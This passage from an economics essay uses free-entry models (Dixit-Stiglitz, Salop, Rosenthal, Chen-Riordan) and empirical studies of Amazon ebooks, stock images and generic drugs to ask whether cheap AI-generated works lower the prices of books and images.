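At that price, the fraction of revenue left after paying for copies is 1/σ. If readers spend S dollars in total and there are n titles, each title takes in S/n and has S/(σn) to put towards its first copy. Newcomers arrive until the next one would make a loss, which happens when S/(σn) equals F. Hence

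number of titles = S/(σF).

F appears in the second formula but not in the first, so halving it doubles the number of titles and leaves the price alone.

If printed novels cost $4 a copy to print and ship, σ is 5 and readers spend $5 million in total, the price is $5. If a first copy costs $10,000, the market supports 100 titles selling 10,000 copies each, and the $1 margins on a title's copies add up to just enough to cover its first copy. If the cost of a first copy falls to $5,000, the market supports 200 titles selling 5,000 copies each, still at $5.

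The price result holds even if the audience is not fixed. In the general version of the model, greater variety can make novels more attractive relative to other goods, so readers may spend more on them. If they do, the number of titles more than doubles, but the price is still c × σ/(σ − 1).

### Free entry when titles compete with their neighbours

Prices do fall in the circle model of Salop (1979), *Monopolistic Competition with Outside Goods*. Each point on the circle stands for a taste, such as a particular mixture of romance and crime, and both readers and novels are spread evenly around it. Every reader buys one novel, and the distance between that novel and the reader's ideal measures the mismatch. A mismatch of a full lap would be as bad as paying t dollars more, and shorter distances are proportionally less bad. Gu and Wenzel (2026), in *Product differentiation, economies of scale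 and entry*, restate the model with L buyers, and the price follows in a few steps.

With n titles, neighbours are 1/n of a lap apart. Suppose one title charges p₁ and its neighbours charge p. A reader at distance x from it is indifferent between the title and the neighbour on that side when

p₁ + tx = p + t(1/n − x).

Solving for x and counting the readers on both sides gives sales of L/n + L(p − p₁)/t. If all prices start out equal, raising one title's price by a small amount brings in that amount on each of L/n sales. It also loses sales at a rate of L/t for each dollar of the rise, and each lost sale was worth p − c. The gain and the loss balance when

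price = c + t/n.

The mark-up is t/n, so it shrinks as titles crowd together. Each seller earns t/n on each of L/n copies, and entry stops when this equals F. That gives

number of titles = √(tL/F) and price = c + √(tF/L).

The market with a million sales fits this model if t is $400. With a marginal cost of $1 and a first-copy cost of $40,000, there are 100 titles at $5 each. When the first-copy cost falls to $20,000, entry stops at 141 titles and the price falls to $3.83. The cost of each novel sold would have fallen by $2 if the number of titles had stayed at 100, but the price falls by only $1.17 because the 41 additional first copies add 83 cents to the cost of each novel sold. If the first-copy cost fell by 90 percent, to $4,000, there would be 316 titles at $2.26 each, and the mark-up would fall by 68 percent.

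This result changes little if each reader buys more when the price is lower. Barro (2024), in *Markups and Entry in a Circular Hotelling Model*, allows for this and finds that the mark-up still depends almost entirely on the spacing between sellers. This is true even when demand is inelastic, because a seller who raises the price loses customers at the border of its market to a neighbouring seller. The finding is an approximation that is accurate when the mark-up is small compared with marginal cost, which is not the case for a $5 download that costs $1 to supply. But it is exact when purchases don't respond to price at all, as in the example here.

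### Why the two models disagree

The difference between fixing what readers spend and fixing how many novels they buy does not explain why the two models disagree. Perloff and Salop show this with a third model, in which each buyer purchases exactly one unit and every brand competes with every other. Buyers place a different random value on each brand, and the price depends on how often a buyer's favourite and second favourite are nearly tied. If there is a maximum value a brand can have, adding many brands brings the values of both choices close to it, and the mark-up disappears as F approaches zero. For some distributions with no maximum, such as an exponential one, the typical gap between first and second choice stays the same however many brands there are. Halving F then doubles the number of brands and leaves the price unchanged, as in Dixit and Stiglitz's model, even though the number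 of purchases is fixed.

The effect of new titles therefore depends on whether they give buyers closer substitutes for the ones they already like. They always do on Salop's circle, where each new title must fall between two existing ones, but never in Dixit and Stiglitz's model. Thisse and Ushchev (2016), in *Monopolistic competition without apology*, explain that a spatial model would behave like Dixit and Stiglitz's only if all titles were the same distance from one another, which for n titles requires n − 1 characteristics. Three points can be equally far apart on a flat page, but a fourth needs a third dimension. Similarly, each new novel would have to differ from all the others in a way that no earlier novels had differed from one another.

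Novels written by AI in imitation of popular genres probably don't meet that condition, so I would expect those genres to behave more like the circle model. Dixit and Stiglitz thought that substitutability would normally rise with the number of products. If σ rises from 5 to 6 as titles multiply, the price of a paperback that costs $4 to produce falls from $5 to $4.80.

Closer substitutes lower the price only if buyers know about them. Perloff and Salop find that when buyers are aware of just k of the brands on sale, the price is the same as if only k brands existed. Suppose that the values a reader places on different novels are spread evenly over a range of $16. In their model, the price is then marginal cost plus $16 divided by the number of titles each reader chooses between. If marginal cost is $1 and each reader knows four titles, the price is $5, whether the shop stocks 100 titles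 or 200. If a better recommendation system made every reader aware of eight, the price would fall to $3. A cheaper first copy directly adds to the titles on sale, but it doesn't directly help readers find them.

### What readers gain from more variety

Even at unchanged list prices, readers can gain from having more to choose from. Dixit and Stiglitz's model puts a number on this. If n titles all sell at price p, the cost of reaching a given level of satisfaction is proportional to

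p × n^(−1/(σ − 1)).

With σ at 5, doubling the number of titles multiplies this cost by 2^(−1/4), or 0.84, a fall of about 16 percent with no change in list prices. Someone who spent $50 a year on novels when there were 100 titles would be equally satisfied spending $42 when there are 200. This is a fall in a quality-adjusted price, and a price index that follows the same titles from year to year would not show it.

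The size of the gain depends heavily on σ.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Fall in the cost of a given satisfaction when titles double |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 29% |
| 5 | 16% |
| 10 | 7% |

The model also assumes that every new title is as good as the old ones and as different from them as they are from each other. Two hundred novels would be worth little more than one hundred if half were near copies of the rest. Readers can gain from variety without each reading more widely. Dixit and Stiglitz note that variety can mean different consumers choosing different products, so a reader of nautical ghost stories may gain a great deal from one new title even if everyone else ignores it.

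On Salop's circle, more titles give readers a better match. The average mismatch costs a reader $1 with 100 titles and 71 cents with 141, a gain of 29 cents on top of the $1.17 fall in price. But the additional 41 titles cost 83 cents for each novel sold, so readers would have done better with the original 100 titles and the full $2 off the price. Gu and Wenzel attribute this kind of excessive entry to business stealing, because a newcomer counts all of its sales as a gain although most of them come from its neighbours. In the standard model, free entry brings in twice as many firms as would be best. In Dixit and Stiglitz's model, by contrast, the market provides exactly as much variety as is desirable if every firm has to cover its costs. Whether doubling the number of titles is a good use of the saving therefore depends, like the price, on how different the new titles are.

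Neither model includes the time readers spend looking through titles. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) adds a search cost that rises for everyone on a platform as the volume of AI works grows. Individual creators don't take this cost into account, and buyers and sellers together can end up worse off even though production is cheaper. In the example with σ at 5, the reader gains $8 a year from the additional titles, which an hour or two of extra searching could easily cancel.

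### Limited time

The break-even example assumed a million sales regardless of the number of titles. The best reason to believe something like that is people's limited time. *Dream machine* (2026), an essay on AI and creative work, says: "The cost of producing work has collapsed; the supply of attention has not."

American data support this for leisure as a whole. People aged 15 and over spent 5.1 hours a day on leisure and sports in 2003, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time-Use Survey* (2004). By 2025, after streaming, smartphones and social media had spread, the figure was 5.16 hours, an increase of at most seven minutes. The survey records only a person's main activity, so it misses music in the car and phone use in front of the television. This probably explains part of the gap between its 2.6 hours of television a day and McKinsey's figure of nearly seven hours of video.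 People may have fit in more entertainment by consuming two things at once, which would not raise the survey's total.

The time people spend on any one kind of entertainment is much less fixed. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), time spent on games and leisure use of computers rose from 25 to 37 minutes a day between 2015 and 2025, while socialising fell from 41 to 35. A cheaper or better product can draw time away from other pastimes even if it can't increase total leisure time.

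People can also buy more works without spending more hours on them. They can buy books they never read, or choose shorter works and fit more into the same evening. A viewer can watch sixty two-minute episodes in the time a two-hour film takes.

Limited time helps explain why lower prices might not sell many more novels in total. Suppose a novel takes eight hours to read and the reader values an hour at $10. The reader then gives up $80 worth of time and $5 in money, so cutting the price to $4 lowers the total by only about 1 percent. But a reader choosing between two novels of the same length would spend the same time on either, so the full $1 difference in price still affects the choice. Scarce time can therefore make total demand for novels unresponsive to price while each seller still faces elastic demand and competition from other sellers.

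How much the audience can grow depends partly on how small it is now. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Americans age 15 and over read for an average of 16 minutes* (2026) implies about 97 hours of reading a year, roughly a tenth of the time people spend watching television. If people moved eight minutes a day from television to novels, television would lose about 5 percent of its hours, and reading time would rise by half. If sales rose in proportion, the 200 titles in the break-even example would share 1.5 million sales instead of a million, and their break-even price would fall from $5 to $3.67.

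## Books and stock images since generation became cheap

Researchers have followed two creative markets closely since AI made the first copy of a work cheaper to produce. On Amazon, anyone can publish an ebook and set its price. On stock-image sites, photographers and illustrators upload pictures that businesses and journalists license, and the site sets the price. The number of works has risen sharply in both markets, but there is much less evidence about prices.

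### New ebooks on Amazon

Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, used Amazon's search page to count the English-language ebooks released each month from 2020 to 2025. Releases stayed near 100,000 a month until mid-2022 and passed 300,000 in late 2025. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* puts the monthly figure at about 120,000 by late 2022, so some of the growth came before ChatGPT. The increase varied widely by category. The busiest month of 2025 had 9.1 times as many new travel books as the busiest month of 2022, and 5.3 times as many self-help books, but only 1.3 times as many in literature and fiction.

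To estimate how many of these books contained AI text, Reimers and Waldfogel ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 randomly chosen titles through Pangram, a program that estimates whether a machine wrote a text. They counted a book as an AI book unless Pangram judged its preview to be entirely human. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of reader reviews, warns that the accuracy of such detectors varies sharply with how a text was produced. But a rough check without a detector gives similar results. If AI accounted for all the growth in releases since 2022, its share would have been 27 percent in 2023, 30 percent in 2024 and 58 percent in 2025, close to what Pangram found.

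| Year | New ebooks | Share with detected AI | Ebooks without detected AI | Gain to readers from AI books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.29 million | near 0 | 1.29 million | – |
| 2023 | 1.76 million | 23% | 1.35 million | 0.4% |
| 2024 | 1.84 million | 34% | 1.22 million | 3.3% |
| 2025 | 3.08 million | 53% | 1.45 million | 7.2% |

Annual book releases rose 2.4-fold between 2022 and 2025. Monthly releases tripled and were still climbing at the end of 2025. Almost all the growth came from AI books.

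Readers use the AI books much less than other books. Reimers and Waldfogel had no sales figures, so they counted each book's customer ratings and projected the count to six years after release so that old and new books could be compared. Ratings are a usable but imprecise substitute for sales. In an older set of Amazon data, the correlation between rating counts and sales (both in logarithms) reached 0.6 about seven months after publication. An AI book gets 61 percent fewer ratings than other books in the same category and month. Its average star rating is also lower, at 4.22 against 4.46.

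The gap in ratings is narrowing. In a separate sample from eight smaller categories, AI books released in 2023 got 89 percent fewer ratings than other books, and those released in 2025 got 78 percent fewer. Much of the gap exists because authors whose earlier books attracted few readers are more likely to use AI. When the same author published both kinds of book, the AI book got 35 percent fewer ratings in 2023 and 29 percent fewer in 2025. The change from 35 to 29 percent is well within the margin of error, so it is weak evidence that AI has become better at writing books.

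### How much readers gained

Even an unpopular book is worth something to the people who choose it. Reimers and Waldfogel use a model to estimate this value as consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they paid. For each year, they compare the surplus from all new ebooks with the surplus from the non-AI ebooks alone. The gain from adding the AI books reaches 7.2 percent in 2025.

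The calculation depends mainly on two numbers. One is a, the share of all use of new ebooks that goes to AI titles. The other is ρ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how readily readers replace one new ebook with another. If new ebooks take up only a small part of the potential market, as they do here, the model reduces to

gain ≈ (1 − a)^(−(1 − ρ)) − 1.

Reimers and Waldfogel take ρ to be 0.443, from their earlier work on book reviews. With that value, a gain of 7.2 percent implies that a is about 12 percent, so AI books accounted for about 12 percent of use, although they made up 53 percent of the titles released in 2025. Without AI books, readers would have replaced part of that use with other books. With the same a, the gain would be 9.8 percent if ρ were 0.25 and 3.2 percent if ρ were 0.75.

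The percentage refers to the surplus from one year's new ebooks, so it would be much smaller as a share of what people get from all the books they read. The benefit is concentrated among moderately popular titles. In categories where releases grew fastest, the 200 most-used new books each month were used no more than before, while lower-ranked books were used more.

Two assumptions could make the estimate too high or too low. It takes the non-AI books as given, which leaves out any that authors would have written if AI competitors hadn't discouraged them. It includes the low prices of the AI books but not any price cuts they forced on other authors.

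This estimate has changed substantially between versions of the paper. In January 2026, Reimers and Waldfogel wrote that AI could eventually raise the surplus from books by a quarter to a half. The seven percent figure comes from their May revision, which added AI detection. The abstract of the latest version, retitled *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), says that AI books raised consumer surplus "modestly" but gives no figure. EconPapers still listed the paper under its old title in May 2026, and its page *Details about Imke Reimers* used the new title in November. Seven percent is therefore the most recent detailed estimate available here, but Reimers and Waldfogel might give a different one now.

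### Self-published novels

Ginsburg and Dhillon, working with Tuhin Chakrabarty and Xinyue Liu, had daily sales and prices, which Reimers and Waldfogel lacked. One of the five largest publishers gave them a panel covering at least 95 percent of the ebooks sold on Amazon each day. They took a random sample of 14,419 self-published genre novels (romance, crime, fantasy and so on) released between January 2023 and March 2026, leaving out books that had barely sold. They ran the full text of each novel through Pangram so that they wouldn't miss machine-written chapters after a human-written opening.

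Pangram flagged more than a quarter of the text as AI-generated in 20 percent of the novels. These novels accounted for 12.1 percent of sales up to 90 days after release. Another 17 percent of the novels contained less AI text, and their share of sales was about proportional to their number. The most successful novel in the first group, however, took in $643,000 in a year from 80,431 sales, or about $8 a copy.

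Ginsburg and Dhillon compare the first quarter of 2026 with the first quarter of 2023. The lower three rows of the table come from dividing figures in the upper three.

| Measure | First quarter of 2026 relative to first quarter of 2023 |
|---|---|
| Novels with at least one sale | 19.2 times |
| Copies sold | 7.3 times |
| Revenue | 8.9 times |
| Copies per selling novel | down 62% |
| Revenue per selling novel | down 54% |
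| Revenue per copy | up 22% |

The first five rows look like the free-entry models of the previous section, with more titles and fewer readers for each. For several reasons, the last row is only weak evidence that prices rose while the market was filling up with cheaply made books.

The sample contains only books released since January 2023, so every novel in it was new in the first quarter of that year, and by 2026 many were two or three years old. If writers tend to launch a novel at a low price and raise it later, revenue per copy would rise as the sample aged, even if newer novels followed the same pricing pattern as earlier ones.

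The sample was nearly empty at the start, which also affects the growth figures. Some readers who bought these novels in 2026 would have been buying older novels in 2023, and the sample excludes those purchases. The 8.9-fold rise in revenue therefore doesn't show whether readers spend more on fiction in total or whether the audience is fixed.

The mix of books may have changed as well. Suppose half the copies sold at the start were $2 novellas and half were $6 novels, an average of $4. If the novels' share rose to 72 percent, revenue per copy would rise by 22 percent without any writer changing a price. The calculation also doesn't adjust for inflation over the three years.

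Where the panel had no price for a day, or a price of zero, Ginsburg and Dhillon filled in the book's median price from its launch period. A novel given away for a week therefore counts as if readers had paid that median price, and a later price cut doesn't show up if the panel has no price for those days. Both substitutions could hide the price cuts that competition from cheap books would be expected to cause. The panel also doesn't separate purchases from reading through Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's ebook subscription, so some of the recorded revenue may be for copies that nobody bought individually.

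### Are AI books cheaper?

Comparing AI books with other books sold in the same period avoids some of these problems. In Ginsburg and Dhillon's sample, novels with substantial AI text made up 12.1 percent of launch sales and 11.3 percent of revenue, while novels with no AI text made up 71.7 percent of sales and 72.5 percent of revenue. Dividing revenue by sales shows that readers paid about 8 percent less per copy for the AI novels. The panel has complete price data for the launch period, though zero prices are still replaced.

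A difference of 8 percent is small if AI has removed most of the work of writing. We would expect a small difference if sellers set prices by what readers will pay rather than by what a novel cost to write. None of the novels in the sample came with a disclosure of whether they contained AI text, so readers who wanted a discount for AI writing could not easily tell which novels contained it.

Reimers and Waldfogel report a much larger difference in list prices, which average $7.94 for AI books and $16.46 for the others. But their sample has about the same number of books from every category, so expensive fields such as law and medicine count for more than they do on Amazon as a whole. AI books are also more common in some categories than in others, and the comparison includes human books from 2020 to 2022. The averages in the eight smaller categories are $7.31 for AI books and $12.01 for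 the others. Neither comparison is between books of the same length on the same subject.

These prices also come from a single moment, so they cannot show whether books are getting cheaper, but they do show how an average could fall without any price cuts. Suppose all new ebooks cost $16.46 in 2022, and by 2025 AI books at $7.94 made up 53 percent of releases while the others stayed at $16.46. The average list price of a new ebook would fall by 27 percent, to $11.97. But readers mostly choose the other books. If only 12 percent of the copies sold were AI books, the average price paid would fall by just 6 percent. The average list price can therefore greatly exaggerate what buyers save.

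A better test would track each title's price over time, or compare the launch prices of similar novels by the same writers in 2023 and 2026. Ginsburg and Dhillon's panel records each title's daily price, so it could support such a test, but they report revenue rather than a price series. They suggest that consumers might benefit from lower book prices, but their published results don't show that prices fell.

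### Do human authors lose?

The two book studies seem to disagree about whether AI books harm human authors. Reimers and Waldfogel conclude that AI has not displaced authors who were active before it arrived. They collected all 479,650 books released in eight categories since 2008 and found that these authors published more from 2024 onwards than authors at the same career stage had before. According to the paper's latest abstract, these authors' output of books without AI stayed stable. Ginsburg and Dhillon find that revenue per novel fell, including for novels with no AI text, and describe the market as diluted.

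Part of the disagreement is about what counts as harm. An author who publishes 20 percent more novels but earns 20 percent less from each does more work for 4 percent less income. Reimers and Waldfogel count books and ratings, which are weak evidence about income. Ginsburg and Dhillon measure revenue per book but don't compare authors' total incomes before and after AI.

The studies also cover different books. Self-published genre novels are only part of Amazon's catalogue, and the eight categories that Reimers and Waldfogel used for this question include economics, world history and American travel. Fans of crime or romance read many similar books, so an AI novel in those genres is probably a closer substitute for a human one than an AI economics book is for a textbook.

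However, these differences don't remove the conflict entirely. Reimers and Waldfogel also find, across all 30 categories, that the typical human-written book attracts about as many ratings as it did before AI. If AI books were taking many readers from human-written books in general, that number should have fallen. The losses may be confined to genre fiction, or may have come too recently to show up clearly in ratings.

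Ginsburg and Dhillon's evidence for dilution is suggestive. To make novels comparable, they count only revenue from pre-orders and the first 90 days on sale. Revenue per selling novel was lower for 2025 novels than for 2023 novels in six of eight genre groups, and in seven when only novels with no AI text are counted. Weak AI novels pulling down the average therefore can't fully explain the decline. In the remaining group, fantasy, supernatural and horror, revenue per novel with no AI text rose by 35 percent. AI reached this group last and to the smallest extent, which fits their explanation. But this is only one group, and fantasy could have become more popular for unrelated reasons. Revenue per novel also rose in 2024 for both AI and human novels, when a steady influx of competitors should have been lowering it.

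They also find that novels with no AI text hold 88 percent of the top 25 places in the genres and months with the fewest AI books, and 63 percent where AI books are most common. Some of this difference is arithmetic, because when more of the books on sale contain AI text, such books will take more of the top places even if they are no more appealing than before and no human author's sales have changed.

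The question matters in American copyright law because courts consider the effect on the market for books when deciding whether AI companies may train on them without permission. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria suggested that a large number of competing AI works could count against a company, but found no evidence of this effect in that case. The effect on prices depends on how authors respond. If lower revenue per novel eventually leads human authors to write less, there will be fewer of the books people read most, and the remaining authors will have less reason to cut their prices.

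### Stock images at a uniform price

Stock images provide a cleaner test of how AI affects production and sales. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied a platform with almost half a billion images and videos. In December 2022 it began accepting AI images if artists labelled them. Because of legal concerns about brand names, it kept them out of a large group of comparable markets, where a market is the set of images for a keyword. Goldberg and Lam could therefore compare markets that AI entered with similar ones that it didn't, using the same difference-in-differences method as the study of Chinese art commissions.

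Their estimates have also changed. The figures in the right-hand column are from a talk that Goldberg (2026) summarised in May in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*.

| Effect of allowing AI images | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Images produced | up 78% | up 136% |
| Active artists | up 88% | up 47% |
| Active artists not using AI | down 23% | down 29% |
| Total sales | up 39% | up 82% |
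| Sales of non-AI images | fell substantially | down 28% |

Both versions find more images, more artists and more sales, but a clear loss for artists who don't use AI. In the ebook results, by contrast, earlier authors kept publishing. One reason may be that AI images compete much better than AI books. In the 2026 estimates, production of non-AI images fell by 15 percent while total production rose by 136 percent, so AI images must make up about 64 percent of new uploads in these markets. By the same calculation, they make up about 60 percent of sales. AI images therefore sell almost in proportion to their number, whereas AI ebooks made up more than half of new titles but only about an eighth of use. Buyers on the platform prefer pictures that nobody has used before, which may favour AI images because they are newer.

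Human artists have adapted partly by making different pictures. Goldberg reports that AI images cluster around similar characteristics and that other artists have moved into niches. Kim and colleagues found that the Pixiv illustrators most exposed to AI began to avoid the tags that appeared on AI images and to draw characters from a wider range of franchises. In a market where artists set their own prices, this would help them keep prices up.

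Artists on the stock-image platform can't attract customers by lowering their prices, even if their costs fall by 90 percent, because the platform charges the same price for every image. It kept this policy when it let AI images in, and Goldberg and Lam note that Getty Images, iStock and Adobe Stock also use uniform pricing. Artists can compete only by uploading more or better images, so uniform pricing almost ensures that the savings lead to more images and more artists. Sales rose less than production in both versions, which implies about 22 or 23 percent fewer sales for each new image. The artist receives a third of the net price of each licence, so average income per image has probably fallen too, although the sales figures may include older images.

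The platform itself could still lower its prices. Buyers pay a monthly subscription for a set number of images, and the platform might charge less if images became cheaper to produce. Goldberg and Lam's method couldn't detect such a cut, because it compares markets with AI images to markets without them, and a lower subscription price would affect both equally. Their study therefore shows that individual artists did not cut prices, because they couldn't, but it provides no evidence on whether AI changed the subscription price.

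The cost of each image a customer uses can fall even if the subscription price stays the same. Suppose a magazine pays $30 a month for up to ten images. If it used to find five it wanted, each cost $6. If a larger selection means it now finds eight, each costs $3.75. Some of the increase in sales may have come from existing subscribers using more images, and some from new subscribers paying the full price, but the published estimates do not separate the two. The average quality of the available images also rose, by 10 percent in the 2026 version, on a measure based on predicted sales. For a magazine that was already subscribing, the quality-adjusted price has probably fallen, although the platform alone sets the monthly bill.

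## How extra sellers can push a price up

Artists on the stock-image platform could not change their prices, but a writer who sells ebooks can. A seller who loses customers to a cheaper rival usually cuts the price to win them back, but sometimes earns more by letting them go and raising the price for those who stay.

### Loyal readers and casual readers

Suppose a novel costs nothing to copy. It has 1,000 fans who would pay up to $10 and 4,000 casual readers who would pay up to $6. At $10 only the fans buy, and the writer earns $10,000. At $6 everyone buys, and the writer earns $30,000, so the writer charges $6.

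Other people then use AI to produce similar novels, and competition keeps their price at $1. Casual readers like these novels just as much as the original, but the fans don't want them. To keep the casual readers, the writer would have to match the $1 price and earn only $5,000. Selling only to the fans at $10 brings in twice as much, so the writer raises the price of the original from $6 to $10. The writer's revenue still falls by two thirds, and the average price paid by all 5,000 readers falls from $6 to $2.80.

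| Price of the substitute | Revenue from matching it | Revenue from fans alone at $10 | Best price for the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| No substitute | $30,000 (at $6) | $10,000 | $6 |
| $4 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $4 |
| $3 | $15,000 | $10,000 | $3 |
| $1 | $5,000 | $10,000 | $10 |

A moderately cheap substitute lowers the price of the original, but a very cheap one raises it. The switch comes when the substitute costs $2, because matching that price earns the writer the same as selling only to fans. The price rises only if nearly all the casual readers leave for the substitute. If 700 of them ignored a $1 substitute, the writer would earn $10,200 by staying at $6, which is more than selling only to fans would earn.

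Rosenthal (1980), in *A Model in which an Increase in the Number of Sellers Leads...*, studied a market where each seller has its own loyal buyers and all the sellers compete for another group that buys from whoever is cheapest. Rivals would undercut any predictable price, so sellers vary their prices at random, much as shops do when they hold sales.

To see why more sellers lead to higher prices, suppose each has 1,000 fans, another 4,000 readers buy the cheapest novel, and everyone would pay up to $10. A seller can always earn $10,000 by charging $10 to its fans. Any lower price p that it sometimes charges must earn the same on average:

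p × (1,000 + 4,000 × chance of being cheapest) = 10,000.

A seller charging $4 must therefore have a 37.5 percent chance of being the cheapest. If it has one rival, that rival must charge more than $4 in 37.5 percent of cases. If it has four, all four must charge more than $4 in 37.5 percent of cases, so each must do so 78 percent of the time.

| Sellers | Average price | Average of the lowest price on offer |
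|---|---|---|
| 2 | $4.02 | $2.99 |
| 3 | $5.54 | $3.35 |
| 5 | $7.10 | $3.63 |

Even readers who always buy the cheapest novel pay more as sellers arrive, but this depends on each new seller bringing 1,000 fans of their own. Someone who publishes AI novels under an unknown name does not have those fans. If several sellers without fans enter, competition among them lowers the price of their novels to the cost of a copy. Casual readers then pay that price, while the established writers charge their fans $10.

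### Brand-name drugs after generics arrive

Prescription drugs offer a test of the loyal-buyer argument, because cheap copies of the same chemical can enter the market when a patent expires. In *Generic Entry and the Pricing of Pharmaceuticals* (1997), Frank and Salkever studied 32 drugs that lost patent protection in the early to mid-1980s. They found strong evidence that brand-name prices rose after generics arrived, a pattern economists call the generic competition paradox. The generics' own prices fell a great deal. In *Generic entry, price competition, and market segmentation in the prescription drug market* (2008), Regan studied 18 drugs and found that each additional generic was associated with a 1 percent rise in the brand's price. The estimate was 2 percent after adjusting for factors including generic makers' choice of which markets to enter.

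The average buyer still pays much less. *The Regulation of Prescription Drug Competition and Market Responses* (Aitken, Berndt and colleagues, 2018) followed six widely prescribed drugs that first faced generics between 2009 and 2013. Brand makers kept raising their prices, but when generic versions of the blood thinner Plavix arrived in 2012, they took 90 percent of prescriptions within two months. The average price of a day's treatment, counting brand and generics together, fell from about $6.50 to $3.50 within one month. For drugs that doctors administer, *Association of Generic Competition With Price Decreases in Physician-Administered Drugs* reports that the average price fell 14.9 percent with one generic competitor and 68.6 percent with four or more.

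More recent data, however, show brand prices rising more slowly after generics arrive. Saha and Xu (2021), in *The 'Generic Competition Paradox' Revisited*, tracked 78 brand-name products from 2009 to 2020 and found that prices rose by 9.9 percent a year before generics arrived and by 4.4 percent a year afterwards. They also report that, relative to drug prices in general, the brand prices went from rising 6.0 percent a year to falling 1.3 percent a year.

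The 1.3 percent fall overstates the change. Their regression includes separate trends for the brand's earlier sales, the number of generics and the presence of a generic authorised by the brand's own maker. The figure applies only when all three are zero, which is never true of a drug facing generic competition. In their simpler regression, which leaves these factors out, brand price growth slows from 6.6 to 1.9 percent a year. Brand prices still rose faster than drug prices in general, but generic entry slowed the rise, whereas it should have sped it up according to the loyal-buyer argument.

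Saha and Xu think the market has changed since the 1980s. Insurers now push patients towards generics, and most American states require pharmacists to dispense the generic unless the doctor forbids it. Saha and Xu's data are list prices before rebates, so they don't show what insurers finally paid. A Canadian study of 81 products, summarised in *What is the impact of intellectual property rules on access to medicines?*, found no significant change in brand prices when generics first arrived. But brand prices rose where four or more generics arrived at the start, compared with markets where fewer did.

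The evidence therefore supports the loyal-buyer effect for some drugs and periods, but not as a general rule. I expect the effect to be weaker for novels, because fans pay the full price and can reread an old novel instead, whereas insured patients pay only part of the price of a brand-name drug and may believe switching drugs is risky.

### Fewer sales, but less sensitive ones

Entry can raise prices even if no group of buyers is strictly loyal. For a seller with one product, the most profitable mark-up is

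mark-up = copies sold / copies lost for each dollar added to the price.

A new rival can lower both numbers on the right. Chen and Riordan (2008), in *Price‐increasing competition*, call the fall in copies sold the market-share effect. It favours a lower price, because a price cut gives up revenue on fewer existing sales. If the remaining sales also respond less to price, this price-sensitivity effect favours a higher price. Sales can respond less because some readers whom a price cut would once have won over now prefer the rival's novel.

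The price rises if the rate at which a seller would lose sales by charging more falls by a larger percentage than the number of copies it sells. In an example from the 2006 version of *Price-Increasing Competition*, the two effects are close in size. Suppose 1,000 readers value a novel at $2 or more, and the number who would buy it at a price p is 1,000 × (2/p)³. Each copy costs $2 to supply. A single seller charges $3, sells 296 copies and would lose sales at a rate of 296 for each dollar added to the price, so the mark-up is $1.

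Now a second novel appears. Readers' values for it have the same distribution as their values for the first, but the two sets of values are unrelated. If both novels cost $3, each sells 252 copies and would lose sales at a rate of 246 copies per dollar of price increase. The first novel's sales have fallen by 15 percent, but that rate has fallen by 17 percent, so each seller gains by charging slightly more. The price settles at $3.04, a rise of just over 1 percent.

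The result depends on how readers' values are spread. In this example, a few enthusiasts would pay far more than everyone else, so the higher the price, the smaller the fraction of remaining buyers who leave after a further small increase. When readers' values for the two novels are unrelated, adding a second seller then raises the price. If values are instead spread evenly between a minimum and a maximum, the fraction who leave grows as the price rises, and a second seller lowers the price. If the fraction is constant, the price stays the same.

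Entry is more likely to raise the price if readers who love one novel tend to dislike the other. If each reader values the two almost equally, competition brings the price close to the cost of a copy. Readers wouldn't benefit in either case if one company owned both novels, because it would charge more than two separate sellers.

### New titles where readers had no alternative

The 2008 paper compares one seller with two. For more sellers, Chen and Riordan use the spokes model, in which possible varieties of a product sit at the ends of spokes that meet at a hub. Each reader wants only two of the varieties, and some varieties may not be on sale. A seller therefore has to charge the same price to readers who could buy from a rival and readers whose only alternative is to buy nothing.

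Suppose the spokes model has ten possible kinds of novel, copies cost nothing to make, and a reader perfectly matched to one kind values any other kind $5 less. The table shows the price derived from the model's demand curve in two cases, one where a perfectly matched novel is worth $7.50 to every reader and one where it is worth $15.

| Kinds of novel on sale | Price if a perfect match is worth $7.50 | Price if a perfect match is worth $15 |
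|---|---|---|
| 8 | $4.33 | $7.86 |
| 9 | $4.58 | $6.25 |
| 10 | $5.00 | $5.00 |

When a novel is worth $7.50, readers without an alternative are more sensitive to price than readers with one. Many of them are poorly matched to the novel and close to not buying, so a seller that served only them would charge $3.75. A seller that served only readers with an alternative would charge $5. A seller that serves both groups charges a price in between, which rises as each new title moves readers from the first group to the second. When a novel is worth $15, readers without an alternative buy even if the match is poor. The seller has no reason to keep the price low for them, so the price falls as new titles give them an alternative.

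The price can therefore rise as AI fills gaps in the range of novels, provided readers were not very keen to begin with. But in this model, every new title is a new variety. A near copy of an existing novel would compete for the same readers, which should lower the price.

### When comparing becomes harder

So far, we have assumed that readers know every title and price. If they have to search, having many more works can weaken competition. Chen and Riordan summarise a 1987 argument by Joseph Stiglitz that more sellers make the lowest price harder to find, so buyers search less and sellers can charge more. Mark Satterthwaite has a related model of services that people choose by reputation, and Chen and Riordan cite evidence that doctors charge more in cities with more doctors per person.

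Suppose novels of a certain kind cost anything from $3 to $7, with every price in that range equally common, and a reader has found one at $5. The next novel has an even chance of being cheaper, and if it is, it saves $1 on average, so looking at it is worth 50 cents. If the time it takes to look is worth 30 cents to the reader, the reader continues. Now suppose half the novels are machine-made and unreadable, and the reader can tell only by opening the sample. Another look is then worth 25 cents, so the reader buys the $5 novel. The highest price worth accepting over another look has risen from $4.55 to $5.19, and sellers who notice can charge more.

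This happens only if the works are hard to judge. If readers could recognise the bad novels from their covers, they would skip them without wasting time or money. Reviews and recommendations also make searching easier. But if readers respond by buying only from writers they already know, each writer has more loyal readers, which can raise prices in the way described above. On a site with one price for everything, like the one Goldberg and Lam studied, harder searching can't raise an individual artist's price.

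### Evidence that entry usually lowers prices

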